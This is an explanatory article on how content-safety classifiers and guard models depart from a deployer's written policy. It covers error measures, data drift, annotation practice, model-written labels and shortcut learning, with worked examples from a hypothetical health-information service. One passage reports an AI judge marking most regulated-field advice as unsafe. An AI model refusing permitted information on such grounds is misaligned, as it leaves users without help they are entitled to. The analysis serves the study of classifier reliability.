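# Why safety classifiers depart from a deployer's policy, and how they degrade as traffic changes

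## What a safety classifier does and how its errors are measured

A safety classifier is a model that decides whether a piece of content breaks a policy. Social platforms run safety classifiers on posts and images, and chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. A guard model is a safety classifier that is built from a language model and screens another model's prompts and responses. The deployer is the organisation that runs the classifier in its product and is responsible for its decisions.

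OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how such a classifier is usually built. People collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, label them under a written policy, and train a model to reproduce the labels. The model is not given the policy. It learns whatever separates the examples labeled safe from those labeled unsafe, which may not be the distinction the policy's writers intended. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier steps on online platforms, where staff have to turn the policy into guidelines for annotators, train those annotators and choose thresholds. The classifier can therefore enforce a different rule from the one the deployer wants, and how much this matters depends on what users send.

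### From message to decision

A safety classifier takes an item of content, such as a user's prompt, a model's response or a post, and usually gives it a score first. A threshold turns that score into a yes or no: the system treats content that scores above it as violating. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide documents a free classifier to which any developer can send text, an image or both. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories (harassment, violence, instructions for self-harm and so on), a yes or no for each category, and one overall flag. In the guide's example, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which counts as a violation, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which does not.

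Guard models often write their verdict as text. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, produces "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (roughly a word). *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models for local language use, derives a score from the probability the model gives to that token, which lets a deployer try other thresholds. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for guard models and moderation services, leaves out every measure that needs a score because many commercial services, including Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail, return only a decision. Deployers who use those services cannot try other thresholds this way.

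A score of 0 can mean that a classifier did not check for a category, rather than that it checked and found nothing. OpenAI's classifier checks several categories in text only, so it returns 0 for each of them when a developer sends an image alone.

When a classifier returns a score or a flag, the deployer can block the message, send it to a human reviewer, log it, or act against the account that sent it. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". According to its guide, a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing it refuses to help with, which is a good reason to follow that advice. If an application streams its replies, the deployer may be unable to block one before the user reads it, because the scores arrive only after the reply is complete. The moderation step also sometimes returns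 an error instead of scores, so the deployer has to decide in advance whether to let unscreened messages through.

Deployers can also chain classifiers. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses a small, fast model to flag anything in either domain, then a slower reasoning model to judge what was flagged. A false alarm by the small model uses some extra computing time, while content it misses never reaches the reasoning model. The same error rate can therefore do more harm at one stage than at another.

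### Counting the errors

A hypothetical health-information service receives 1,000,000 messages a day. Its policy prohibits requests for help using medicines to harm someone or obtaining them illegally. It allows frank questions about drug safety, such as what dose of a painkiller is dangerous or whether a recreational drug interacts with an antidepressant. On an ordinary day, 1% of messages violate the policy. The classifier flags 90% of those messages and 1% of the messages the policy allows.

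| | Violates the policy | Allowed by the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 980,100 | 981,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Four measures describe this table:

- *Prevalence* is the share of traffic that violates the policy: 10,000 out of 1,000,000, or 1%.
- *Recall* is the share of violating messages that the classifier flags: 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%.
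- The *false positive rate* is the share of allowed messages that the classifier flags: 9,900 out of 990,000, or 1%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that really violate the policy: 9,000 out of 18,900, or 47.6%.

More than half of the flags are wrong, then, although the classifier catches nine violations in ten and passes 99 allowed messages in a hundred. Allowed messages outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1, and 1% of the large group is more than 90% of the small one. With $\pi$ for prevalence, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false positive rate, *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, gives the general relation:

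$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same, precision falls as violations become rarer, so a classifier will have lower precision on live traffic than on a test set where violations are much more common.

Which measure a deployer should watch depends on what happens to flagged messages. If the service blocks them, it turns away 9,900 people a day who asked something permitted. If it sends them to reviewers who spend a minute on each, the reviewers need 315 hours a day and spend more than half of that time on permitted messages. *TWGuard* includes the false positive rate among its measures for similar practical reasons, because false positives annoyed users and raised maintenance costs in its authors' deployment.

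Papers on classifiers often report single figures that combine these measures. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is about 0.62 for the health service and, like precision, it changes with prevalence. The *area under the precision-recall curve* is the area below the line formed by plotting precision against recall at every threshold. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists one such area for each category of its moderation model. The area is a fair way to compare two models before anyone has picked a threshold, but a deployer runs at one threshold, and the area does not measure how many messages the classifier gets wrong there.

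The simplest summary is the *error rate*, the share of all messages that the classifier gets wrong. The health service's classifier has 1,000 misses and 9,900 false flags, so its error rate is 1.09%. A classifier that never flagged anything would have a slightly lower error rate, 1.00%. The error rate counts a missed violation and a false flag as equally bad, which few deployers believe. Compared with having no classifier, this one prevents 9,000 misses but adds 9,900 false flags, so it is worth using if a miss is more than 1.1 times as bad as a false flag. That is easily true for many safety policies, but the deployer has to judge it separately from the error rate. The error rate is useful for tracing where errors come from.

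### The disagreement region

Three objects are enough to describe the whole situation.

The *intended policy*, written $g$, is the decision the deployer would make on each message after careful review. We set $g(x)=1$ if message $x$ violates the policy and $g(x)=0$ otherwise. Nobody can write $g$ down in full. It exists only in the sense that the deployer's best reviewers could reach a verdict on any particular message, given enough time.

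The *learned policy*, written $f$, is the set of decisions the trained classifier makes at its operating threshold. Moving the threshold changes $f$, even if the model stays the same.

*Live traffic*, written $Q$, is the probability distribution of incoming messages. If 3% of messages are about vaccines, $Q$ assigns those messages a total probability of 0.03.

The *disagreement region* $D$ is the set of inputs on which $f$ and $g$ give different answers, and the error rate is the weight that live traffic puts on it:

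$$\text{error rate} = \Pr_{x \sim Q}\big[f(x) \neq g(x)\big] = Q(D), \qquad D = \{x : f(x) \neq g(x)\}$$

This is the standard definition in the theory of learning under changing data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define a classifier's error as the probability that it disagrees with a labelling function, averaging the absolute difference between the two. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, spell out that when both functions answer only 0 or 1, the average is exactly the probability above. (The term "disagreement region" has a wider use in research on active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. There, as in *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024), it means the inputs on which at least two of a whole set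 of candidate classifiers disagree. Here there are just two functions, $f$ and $g$.)

The region has two parts. One holds the violations that the classifier misses, the other the allowed messages that it flags, and their weights follow from the measures above:

$$Q(D) = \pi(1-R) + (1-\pi)F = 0.001 + 0.0099 = 0.0109$$

A classifier's error rate depends on how often people send the messages it gets wrong, not on how many different messages those are. A classifier can be wrong about a vast range of messages and still have an error rate near zero if nobody sends them. It can also do badly because it is wrong about one short, popular question. The error rate therefore depends on the policy and the traffic as well as the classifier, and the same model can be excellent in one product and poor in another.

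The same message can violate the policy in some conversations and be harmless in others. Suppose the classifier receives only the message's text, while the deployer's reviewers can read the surrounding conversation and would find a violation 70% of the time. Ben-David and colleagues allow for this by letting the labelling function take values between 0 and 1, here 0.7. A classifier that flags the text is wrong 30% of the time, and one that passes it is wrong 70% of the time. No rule that uses only the text can have an error rate below 30% on this message, so the deployer has to give the classifier more context to reduce the error further.

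### Two ways for the error rate to rise

Suppose that a deployer measures the error rate in January, leaves the classifier untouched, and measures again in June. By then traffic has changed from $Q$ to $Q'$ and the intended policy from $g$ to $g'$. The change in the error rate splits exactly into two pieces:

$$Q'(f \neq g') - Q(f \neq g) = \underbrace{Q'(f \neq g) - Q(f \neq g)}_{\text{traffic moved}} \;+\; \underbrace{Q'(f \neq g') - Q'(f \neq g)}_{\text{policy moved}}$$

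The traffic piece is positive when traffic shifts toward the disagreement region. The classifier was already wrong about those messages in January, but people sent few of them, so the mistake had little effect and a test on January's traffic would hardly have detected it. The policy piece is positive when the region grows, which can happen even if traffic stays the same. Decisions that were right in January are wrong in June because the deployer now wants something else, or because the same words now mean something else.

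If different messages replace 2% of the traffic, the error rate can rise by at most two percentage points, which happens if the classifier handled all the replaced messages correctly and gets all the new ones wrong. The error rate can also fall, if the classifier was getting the replaced messages wrong. Ben-David and colleagues prove a similar bound: the error on new data is at most the error on old data, plus a distance between the two distributions of inputs, plus the difference between the two labelling functions. They expect the difference in labelling to be small in practice. That seems fair for one of their examples, a spam filter that moves from existing users to a new one, since people mostly agree on what spam is. A deployer that revises its policy several times a year cannot assume the difference will be small.

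(The classifier can change as well. OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that custom rules built on the scores may need recalibration. The disagreement region then moves because $f$ did.)

### Covariate, prior and concept shift

Researchers sort changes in data by what changes and what stays fixed. The table follows the definitions in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023). In the table, "class" means either the violating or the allowed messages. Any of these shifts is called *drift* when it happens during deployment.

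| | Which inputs arrive | What each class looks like | Correct label of a given input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | changes | changes | stays the same |
| Prior shift | changes, because prevalence does | stays the same | stays the same, except where one text can belong to either class |
| Concept shift | stays the same in the pure case | changes | changes |

**Covariate shift** is a change in the mix of inputs while the correct label for each input stays the same. Suppose the health service raises its limit on message length, and users begin to paste in whole hospital discharge letters with questions about them. (González and colleagues use a similar example, Twitter's move from 140 to 280 characters in 2017.) The policy allows all of these letters, but they are dense with drug names and doses, and the classifier flags a tenth of them. If 20,000 letters a day replace 20,000 ordinary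 messages, they add 2,000 false flags and remove only the 218 or so errors made on the ordinary messages. The overall error rate rises from 1.09% to 1.27%. A surge of frank drug-safety questions would have a similar effect if the classifier wrongly flagged many of them.

**Prior shift** is a change in the prevalence of violating messages when violating and non-violating messages each look the same as before. Suppose a forum for people who trade prescriptions links to the service, and violating messages double to 20,000 a day out of the same million. If the newcomers ask for the same things in the same words as earlier violators, recall stays at 90% and the false positive rate at 1%, because each rate depends only on what the messages in one class look like. The classifier now makes 2,000 misses and 9,800 false flags a day, an error rate of 1.18%.

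González and colleagues remark that this condition is hard to satisfy or verify in practice, and that a rise in prevalence often comes from just one hidden subgroup. Suppose that all 10,000 additional messages ask about a single sedative, and that the classifier catches only half of such requests. Recall over all violations then drops from 90% to 70%. Prevalence has doubled, as in the earlier example, but this is a form of covariate shift because violating messages as a class now look different.

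**Concept shift** is a change in the correct label of the same input, because its meaning or the policy has changed. Suppose the service allows questions about ordering prescription medicines from pharmacies abroad and gets 5,000 a day, none of which the classifier flags. After a change in the law, the deployer prohibits them. The error rate rises from 1.09% to 1.59%, even though the messages are the same as the day before. There are now 15,000 violating messages a day and the classifier still catches 9,000, so recall falls from 90% to 60%. Precision stays at 47.6%, because the classifier flags the same 18,900 messages and the same 9,000 of them violate the policy. A deployer that reviewed only flagged messages would therefore not notice the fall in recall.

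Authors use different names for these shifts. Prior shift is also called label shift, target shift or global drift, and *Shift Happens* (2021) uses "concept shift" only where either the mix of inputs or the prevalence stays fixed. A bigger problem is that prior shift and covariate shift can overlap. If every text has one correct label, a change in prevalence alone changes which inputs arrive but not their labels, so it also meets the plain definition of covariate shift. González and colleagues separate the two by requiring that covariate shift also change what the classes look like.

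A deployer may be unable to tell which kind of shift has changed its live traffic. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish prior shift from covariate shift. Suppose that the health service starts to receive many more messages that mention lethal doses. More people may mean harm, or a television drama may have made more people curious. The messages could read much the same either way, so the deployer would need other evidence, such as where the new users came from or careful human labels on a sample of their messages.

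## How the intended policy is lost before training

A classifier can depart from its deployer's policy even before traffic changes. Some of the mismatch arises in training, but much of it arises earlier, when people turn the intended policy into labelled examples and lose parts of it. The classifier, in OpenAI's words, "never actually sees the safety policy", so it cannot learn a distinction that the labels do not record.

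### From an intention to a set of labels

Palla and colleagues describe the policy documents that platforms write. Platform-wide rules state the principles, product policies apply them to one service, and annotation guidelines set out how labelers should decide particular cases. The labeled content makes up the training set.

Suppose a woman tells the health-information service that her father has taken two extra doses of his painkiller, then asks in a second message how many tablets would kill him. The written policy allows her question because it permits frank questions about dangerous doses. The deployer made this exception because frightened relatives need answers quickly, but the policy leaves out that reason. Annotators therefore have little to guide them when they meet a case the rules don't mention, such as a novelist who wants a believable poisoning.

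The annotation guideline has to be short, since annotators may judge hundreds of messages a day. Under it, annotators might have to mark questions about lethal amounts as violating unless the message includes a safety reason. This exception is narrower than the policy's, which never required users to give a reason. An annotator who sees only the woman's second message finds no safety reason and marks it as violating. Her question is then labeled 1 in the training set, the same label given to a detailed plan to poison a husband. The set does not record how serious each message was or which rule the annotator applied.

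Exceptions take up much of a real policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted the words in four platforms' policies. On the social network Bluesky, the definitions of the moderation labels take 242 words out of 3,014. The rest explains the principles behind the labels and sets out what each one covers and exempts. Meta's policy runs to 26,298 words, of which the definitions take 1,854. When the researchers gave general-purpose models only Bluesky's definitions, the models flagged many more posts than human labellers did. Detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. (Bluesky does not publish the rules its moderators follow, so the researchers had a language model draft these details, mostly from a vendor's documentation. The result is evidence for the value of detailed exceptions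 in general, rather than of Bluesky's own.)

Labels also go out of date. Palla and colleagues note that when a platform revises its guidelines, relabeling the existing data is often impractical. The training set then mixes two versions of the policy. If three-quarters of the examples on some question predate the revision, a classifier that follows the more common label will learn the old rule.

Annotators often improve a policy by trying it on invented edge cases and reporting what is unclear. Palla and colleagues add that individual mistakes average out in a large set of labels, but this happens only if the mistakes point in different directions. When the guideline is stricter than the policy, every careful annotator makes the same mistake, and a classifier trained on more of their labels learns it more reliably.

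Let $h(x)$ be the label that message $x$ ends up with after all these steps. The classifier's error rate on live traffic then lies between two limits:

$$\big|\,Q(h \neq g) - Q(f \neq h)\,\big| \;\le\; Q(f \neq g) \;\le\; Q(h \neq g) + Q(f \neq h)$$

Because there are only two possible answers, a classifier that departs from a wrong label gives the right answer, while one that reproduces the label repeats its mistake. Suppose that 3% of labels are wrong and the classifier departs from the labels on 2% of messages. Its true error rate is between 1% and 5%, depending on how many of those departures fall on wrong labels. A deployer that tests it on held-out examples from the same labelling process will measure 2% wherever the true rate falls in that range, because the test set contains the same kinds of mistake as the training set.

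### A vendor's categories

Many deployers install a guard model whose developer has already chosen what counts as harmful, instead of commissioning their own labels. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), the first Llama Guard used six categories of Meta's own, while later versions use 13 hazards defined by MLCommons, a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups. Meta trained and tested each version within a single set of categories. A good test score therefore shows that the model fits those categories, which may differ from the ones the deployer would have chosen. The health service could find that a vendor's category for dangerous advice covers half of the questions the service wants to answer, and that no category covers buying medicines illegally.

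Tests show these differences between vendors. *Poly-Guard* compared 19 guard models across eight domains and found that each did well in some domains and poorly in others. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guard models from the Qwen team, found that policies were inconsistent among public benchmarks and among guard models, more so for users' prompts than for models' responses. The team added a third label, "Controversial", which a deployer can treat as unsafe in a strict mode or safe in a loose one. This is useful, but the deployer can only choose how to treat the group as a whole, because the Qwen team has already decided what belongs in it.

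A deployer can also build its own labels from a vendor's scores, as Bluesky does for images. According to Majumdar and colleagues, Bluesky sends each image to Hive, a commercial service that returns scores for 128 classes, and its own software then applies fixed rules to those scores. A self-harm score of at least 0.96 produces the label "self-harm", and a high enough score for visible underwear produces the label "sexual". Hive's definition of each class thus becomes part of Bluesky's policy in practice. If none of the chosen classes covers the harm in an image, the image gets no automatic label, even if the harm would be obvious to a person.

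### How far Bluesky's labels and Llama Guard's depart from a careful reading

Majumdar and colleagues built ModerationBench, a benchmark for directly comparing a platform's policy, its deployed system and other classifiers. They collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts from March to December 2025, along with the labels Bluesky's moderation service had attached, and drew four sets of 1,000 posts.

| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Share they judged unsafe |
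|---|---|---|
| Random | Uniform sample of all posts | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts most similar in content to the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts from verified news media, universities, governments and similar bodies | 0% |

Here, a post is "unsafe" if it meets the definition of one of Bluesky's labels. Bluesky allows some of these posts, such as consensual adult content that has the right label.

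Two co-authors judged every post independently, using Bluesky's published definitions and a codebook they had developed in a pilot on 100 posts. A third settled the disputes that remained. The researchers report a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.813. Kappa compares the observed rate of agreement, $p_o$, with the rate $p_e$ that two labellers would reach by chance if each used the labels as often as they did but at random:

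$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two labellers differed on 314 of the 4,000 posts, so the observed agreement, $p_o$, is about 0.92. Roughly 30% of posts are unsafe, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is about 0.58. This gives a kappa of 0.81.

On the random posts, Bluesky's deployed system flagged no safe posts but found only 12% of the unsafe ones. The near-moderated set contains many more of its misses, because 34.6% of those posts were unsafe and none had a label. But the researchers chose these posts because they resembled labelled ones, so that figure is not an estimate of how common misses are across Bluesky.

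They also compared Llama Guard 4, a recent version of Meta's guard model that handles images as well as text, with Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it was built from. Results on the random posts were as follows.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's deployed system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Llama Guard 4 with its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 with Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
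| Llama 4 Scout with Bluesky's policy | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.5 with Bluesky's policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

With its own categories, Llama Guard raised about ten false alarms for every unsafe post it found. It also flagged 15% of the posts from news media, governments and similar sources, none of which the co-authors thought unsafe. Putting Bluesky's policy in the prompt cut that share to 4.5% and raised F1 on the random posts from 0.14 to 0.24, so part of the problem was that the model had been applying categories other than Bluesky's. But Llama 4 Scout scored 0.44 with the same policy, so a large gap remained even when both models had the same instructions.

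Majumdar and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of categories makes a model hard to steer with a new policy. This is plausible but probably incomplete, because Shieldstral, a guard model trained to accept different policies, also did worse than its general-purpose counterpart in their tests, with an F1 of 0.13 compared with 0.35. Both guard models learned to screen conversations with chatbots, so the unfamiliar kind of content may explain some of their errors.

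The reference labels deserve some caution. The co-authors are not professional moderators, and they worked from public definitions, while Bluesky's moderators follow rules that outsiders cannot read. The co-authors judged 16.3% of the moderated posts safe, but Bluesky may have made mistakes on those posts, or it may have intended something its public definitions leave out. The labellers also saw each post without the surrounding conversation, which matters a good deal for a label such as "rude". The kappa of 0.813 pools all four sets, and the labellers agreed less well on violations in ordinary traffic than that figure suggests. They initially differed on 31 of the random posts, more than the 27 they finally judged unsafe.

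The scores on the random set are also imprecise because it contains only 27 unsafe posts. Bluesky's recall of 12% corresponds to about three posts, which is compatible with a true recall of about 2% to 29%. Even at 29%, Bluesky's system would miss most of what its published definitions cover. The ranking of models with similar F1 scores is much less certain.

### Annotators who disagree

When several people label each item, the usual practice is to keep the label that most of them chose. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, measured the effect of this on HateXplain, a public collection of 20,148 posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A classifier trained on the majority labels had an overall accuracy of 69%, matching the majority label on 80% of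 the test posts where annotators had agreed and 58% of those where they had not.

When annotators split two to one, one of the three picked at random matches the majority only two-thirds of the time, so the classifier's 58% is not as poor as it sounds. Its confidence is the more serious problem. When it misclassified posts on the boundary between hateful and offensive, it gave the wrong label an average probability of 0.71. The majority vote had reduced each split decision to a single label, so the classifier could not learn which cases were close.

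Muhumuza and colleagues then tried to restore the lost information. They trained a second classifier on the proportion of annotators who chose each label, and a third with a separate output for each annotator, whose predictions they averaged. Accuracy on disputed posts did not improve. It was 58% for the second classifier and fell to 55% for the third. Average confidence in wrong answers on boundary posts fell to 0.65 for the second and 0.50 for the third. This lower confidence could still help a deployer that sends uncertain cases to human reviewers.

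How much this disagreement matters depends on the policy. In 43% of the disputed test posts, the annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. A deployer that prohibits both can ignore those disputes, but one that prohibits hate and allows offensive language has to resolve them to know which posts its policy prohibits.

Carelessness does not seem to explain most of the disputes over whether a post was hateful or offensive. HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that led them to their label. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels for a boundary post, more than half of the words that either annotator highlighted were highlighted by both. These pairs had mostly noticed the same words but drawn the line between hateful and offensive in different places. Three annotators per post are too few, though, to tell whether a particular dissenter had a different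 standard or misread the post.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to separate the causes. They used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people, fitted a simple set of rules to each rater's answers, and compared those rules with rules fitted to experts' answers. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy did not specify whether this was acceptable. Ratings also differed between groups. When the chatbot suggested tea for a cough in one conversation, raters with a college education tended to call it unsafe, while raters with less education tended to call it safe.

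A deployer should respond differently in each of these cases. It can rewrite the instructions if people misread them and clarify the policy if it is ambiguous, but if people hold different values, it has to decide whose judgement to follow. A majority vote produces a single label in every case and leaves no record of which problem there was. (The fitted rules only approximate how each person decided, so they are better for finding places to investigate than for proving why someone chose a label.)

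The vote can also reliably pick the wrong answer. Suppose that the health service receives a message that uses slang to ask where to buy sedatives illegally, and that 30% of annotators know the slang. If each annotator recognises it with probability $p$, a majority of three marks the message as violating with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.216$$

With five annotators the probability falls to 0.163. The deployer's best reviewers would side with the minority, and paying for more annotators makes the training label worse. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that minority groups are outvoted in the same way when they judge speech that targets them.

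Some developers keep the disagreement among annotators in their training labels. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a family of Polish safety classifiers, is trained on the percentage of annotators who put a text in each category. Computing precision and recall still requires a yes or no, so a text counts as belonging to a category when at least 60% of annotators put it there. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a paper on grading the severity of cyberbullying, found that two models with the same accuracy on majority labels can differ greatly in how well they match the full distribution of annotators' labels. A deployer that wants to know whether a classifier has preserved the spread of opinion therefore has to measure it directly.

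### Labels written by another model

Human labeling is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a language model to label data instead. This removes disagreement between annotators, but the labels then depend on what that one model classifies as harmful.

Oesterling and colleagues had five language models, two from OpenAI and three from the Qwen family, label chatbot responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Any two of them gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the responses, even when both came from the same family. These figures put a lower limit on the models' errors without anyone having to know the intended policy. Wherever two models give different yes-or-no answers, exactly one of them departs from the policy, so

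$$\Pr(h_1 \neq g) + \Pr(h_2 \neq g) \;\ge\; \Pr(h_1 \neq h_2)$$

If two models differ on 20% of the responses, their average error rate on that dataset is at least 10%, whatever the deployer's policy is. The average may be higher because both models can be wrong on the same response.

Many of these errors lean in one direction. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared several language models as judges of other models' responses. On one group of questions, Anthropic's Haiku marked most responses as unsafe, with the explanation that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. If the health service used a labeller that applied the same standard, its training set would label much of what the service exists to provide as prohibited. Other models err in the opposite direction. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection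 Pipeline* (2026), a review, cites work in which two older models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, labelled too little content as abusive across several datasets and prompts. Collecting more labels from the same model will not remove this kind of bias. The review also describes cases where a model labelled a sentence harmful under one prompt template and neutral under another, so whoever chose the template made a policy decision, perhaps without noticing.

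It can be hard for a deployer to find out who wrote the labels. WildGuardMix, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, is a common source of training data for guard models. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes its training set as nearly 87,000 largely synthetic examples labeled by GPT-4, and its test set as 1,725 items labeled by humans. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes the data as a mixture of human and model labels. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model trained on the same data, calls the training labels human-annotated, with harm categories added by GPT-4.1. If the first description is right, that guard model learned GPT-4's judgments of what is unsafe, and deployers who rely on the *GLiGuard* paper will think people made those judgments.

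Model-written labels can still be better than the labels they replace. *Protect* (2025), which presents a set of guardrails for businesses, reports that a manual audit of public safety datasets found many labels based on keywords rather than on what the text meant. A classifier trained on such labels is likely to learn the keywords as a shortcut. The developers had a language model propose new labels with explanations, then checked samples of the changes against their own guidelines. The new labels take account of context that the old ones ignored, but only the sample checks apply the developers' policy rather than the model's.

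### Unclear policies and hidden ones

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the group it targets use among themselves, with pride or affection. Most hate speech policies, read generously, would allow this, but annotators have repeatedly marked the same words as hateful. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used reclaimed slurs to audit four moderation models: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. They compared these with four general-purpose models and with Perspective API, an older toxicity classifier.

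Chance and Chang used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming that its author also belonged to the community. The majority vote classed about 59% of the posts as reclaimed uses and the rest as derogatory. Chance and Chang asked models that could answer in words to choose between these two labels. For the other models, they counted a verdict of "unsafe" or "harmful" as "derogatory".

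The models agreed poorly with the community's labels, with a kappa between −0.10 and 0.30 across all three slurs. For the n-word, nearly every model agreed with the annotators less often than chance would predict, and the best kappa was only 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, for an accuracy of 37%. Labelling every post "reclaimed" would have scored 59%. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, both after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. Specialised moderation models were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose ones.

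Some of this failure comes from the test. The annotators were told to assume that the author was a member of the community, which is information that a model given only the text does not have. WildGuard's developers also built it to judge requests to a chatbot, not social media posts. The results for Omni-Moderation are harder to interpret, because Chance and Chang report written explanations from it, whereas OpenAI's guide describes a service that returns only scores and flags. The audit therefore measures how these models handle a task they were not designed for, though a 100% flagging rate on reclaimed posts is still unacceptable for a platform that uses WildGuard for moderation.

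Chance and Chang distinguish between two faults in a moderation model's policy. A policy is *under-specified* if people can read it but it does not settle the case. For example, ShieldGemma's hate speech policy prohibits racial slurs and permits positive references to a protected group, but a reclaimed slur can be both. A policy is *opaque* if people cannot trace a decision back to it. WildGuard's documentation lists 13 kinds of harm, but the model returns only yes or no, so a deployer cannot tell which kind of harm a post was flagged for. WildGuard's policy is also under-specified, because its category for toxic language and hate speech has no definition. Omni-Moderation's categories have public definitions, but its policy is still partly opaque because the score at which content counts as a violation is not visible.

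A reasonably clear policy is not enough either, because a classifier may not follow it. Llama Guard 3's hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". Chance and Chang argue that reclaimed use within a community does neither, yet the model assigned reclaimed and derogatory posts to largely the same categories, overwhelmingly hate.

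The distinction matters for repairs because a deployer can add a sentence to an under-specified policy if the model reads that policy when it judges a post. Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation, and the model's F1 for identifying reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They attribute the improvement mainly to a general drop in scores, which corrected a model that had been flagging too much, and warn that the amended policy could let more real abuse through. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, as the audit used them, had no comparable place to add the sentence.

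## What the classifier learns from its labels

Even if the policy is clear and every training label is correct, the classifier can still learn the wrong rule, because many rules fit any finite set of examples.

### Many rules fit the same examples

A simplified version of the health service's policy might prohibit only requests for help misusing a drug. Staff might then collect 1,000 violating messages, all of which name a drug, and 1,000 allowed messages about sleep, diet and appointments, none of which name one.

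| | Names a drug | Names no drug |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how to misuse a drug | 1,000 | 0 |
| Asks something allowed | 0 | 1,000 |

The deployer wants the classifier to flag messages that ask how to misuse a drug. A classifier that flags every message that names a drug fits all 2,000 labels just as well. If the staff hold back 400 random messages for testing, both rules score 100%, because the test messages come from the same two filled cells.

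The two empty cells are the disagreement region, and live traffic contains messages that belong in them. Suppose that 200,000 of the service's 990,000 allowed messages a day name a drug, and that 1,500 of its 10,000 violating messages don't (they mention "my mother's heart pills", for example). The drug-name rule made no errors on the test, but here it wrongly flags the 200,000 and misses the 1,500, an error rate of 20.15%.

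A few counterexamples don't help much. If ten of the 1,000 allowed messages name a drug, the drug-name rule still classifies 99.5% of the collection correctly. A random test set of 400 messages will contain two of the ten on average, and about one in nine such sets will contain none.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it could return many predictors with about the same score on held-out data. They trained the same systems repeatedly, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets a model's starting weights. In image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, models with nearly equal held-out scores behaved differently on tests designed to probe what they had learned.

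Toxicity classifiers show the same effect. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to detect toxic text and found that the decision on about 30% of texts could change with the random seed. The models disagreed even on some texts that human annotators had judged unanimously, so ambiguity can't fully explain the disagreement. A deployer that retrains its classifier on identical data may therefore get the same test score but a different disagreement region.

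Sometimes a shortcut is the best predictor of the labels. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show, so a model that ignored them could score worse on held-out photographs. Training on more photographs of the same kind would only make the classifier rely more on the marks.

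### Why training favours the easy rule

During training, each example pushes the model's score up or down. With the usual loss function for yes-or-no labels, the size of the push is the gap between the predicted probability and the label. If the model gives a violating message a probability of 0.5, the message pushes the score up by 0.5. Once the model has learned to associate drug names with violations and gives the message 0.99, the push is only 0.01, so the message does little to teach the model the harder distinction between asking about a drug and asking how to misuse it.

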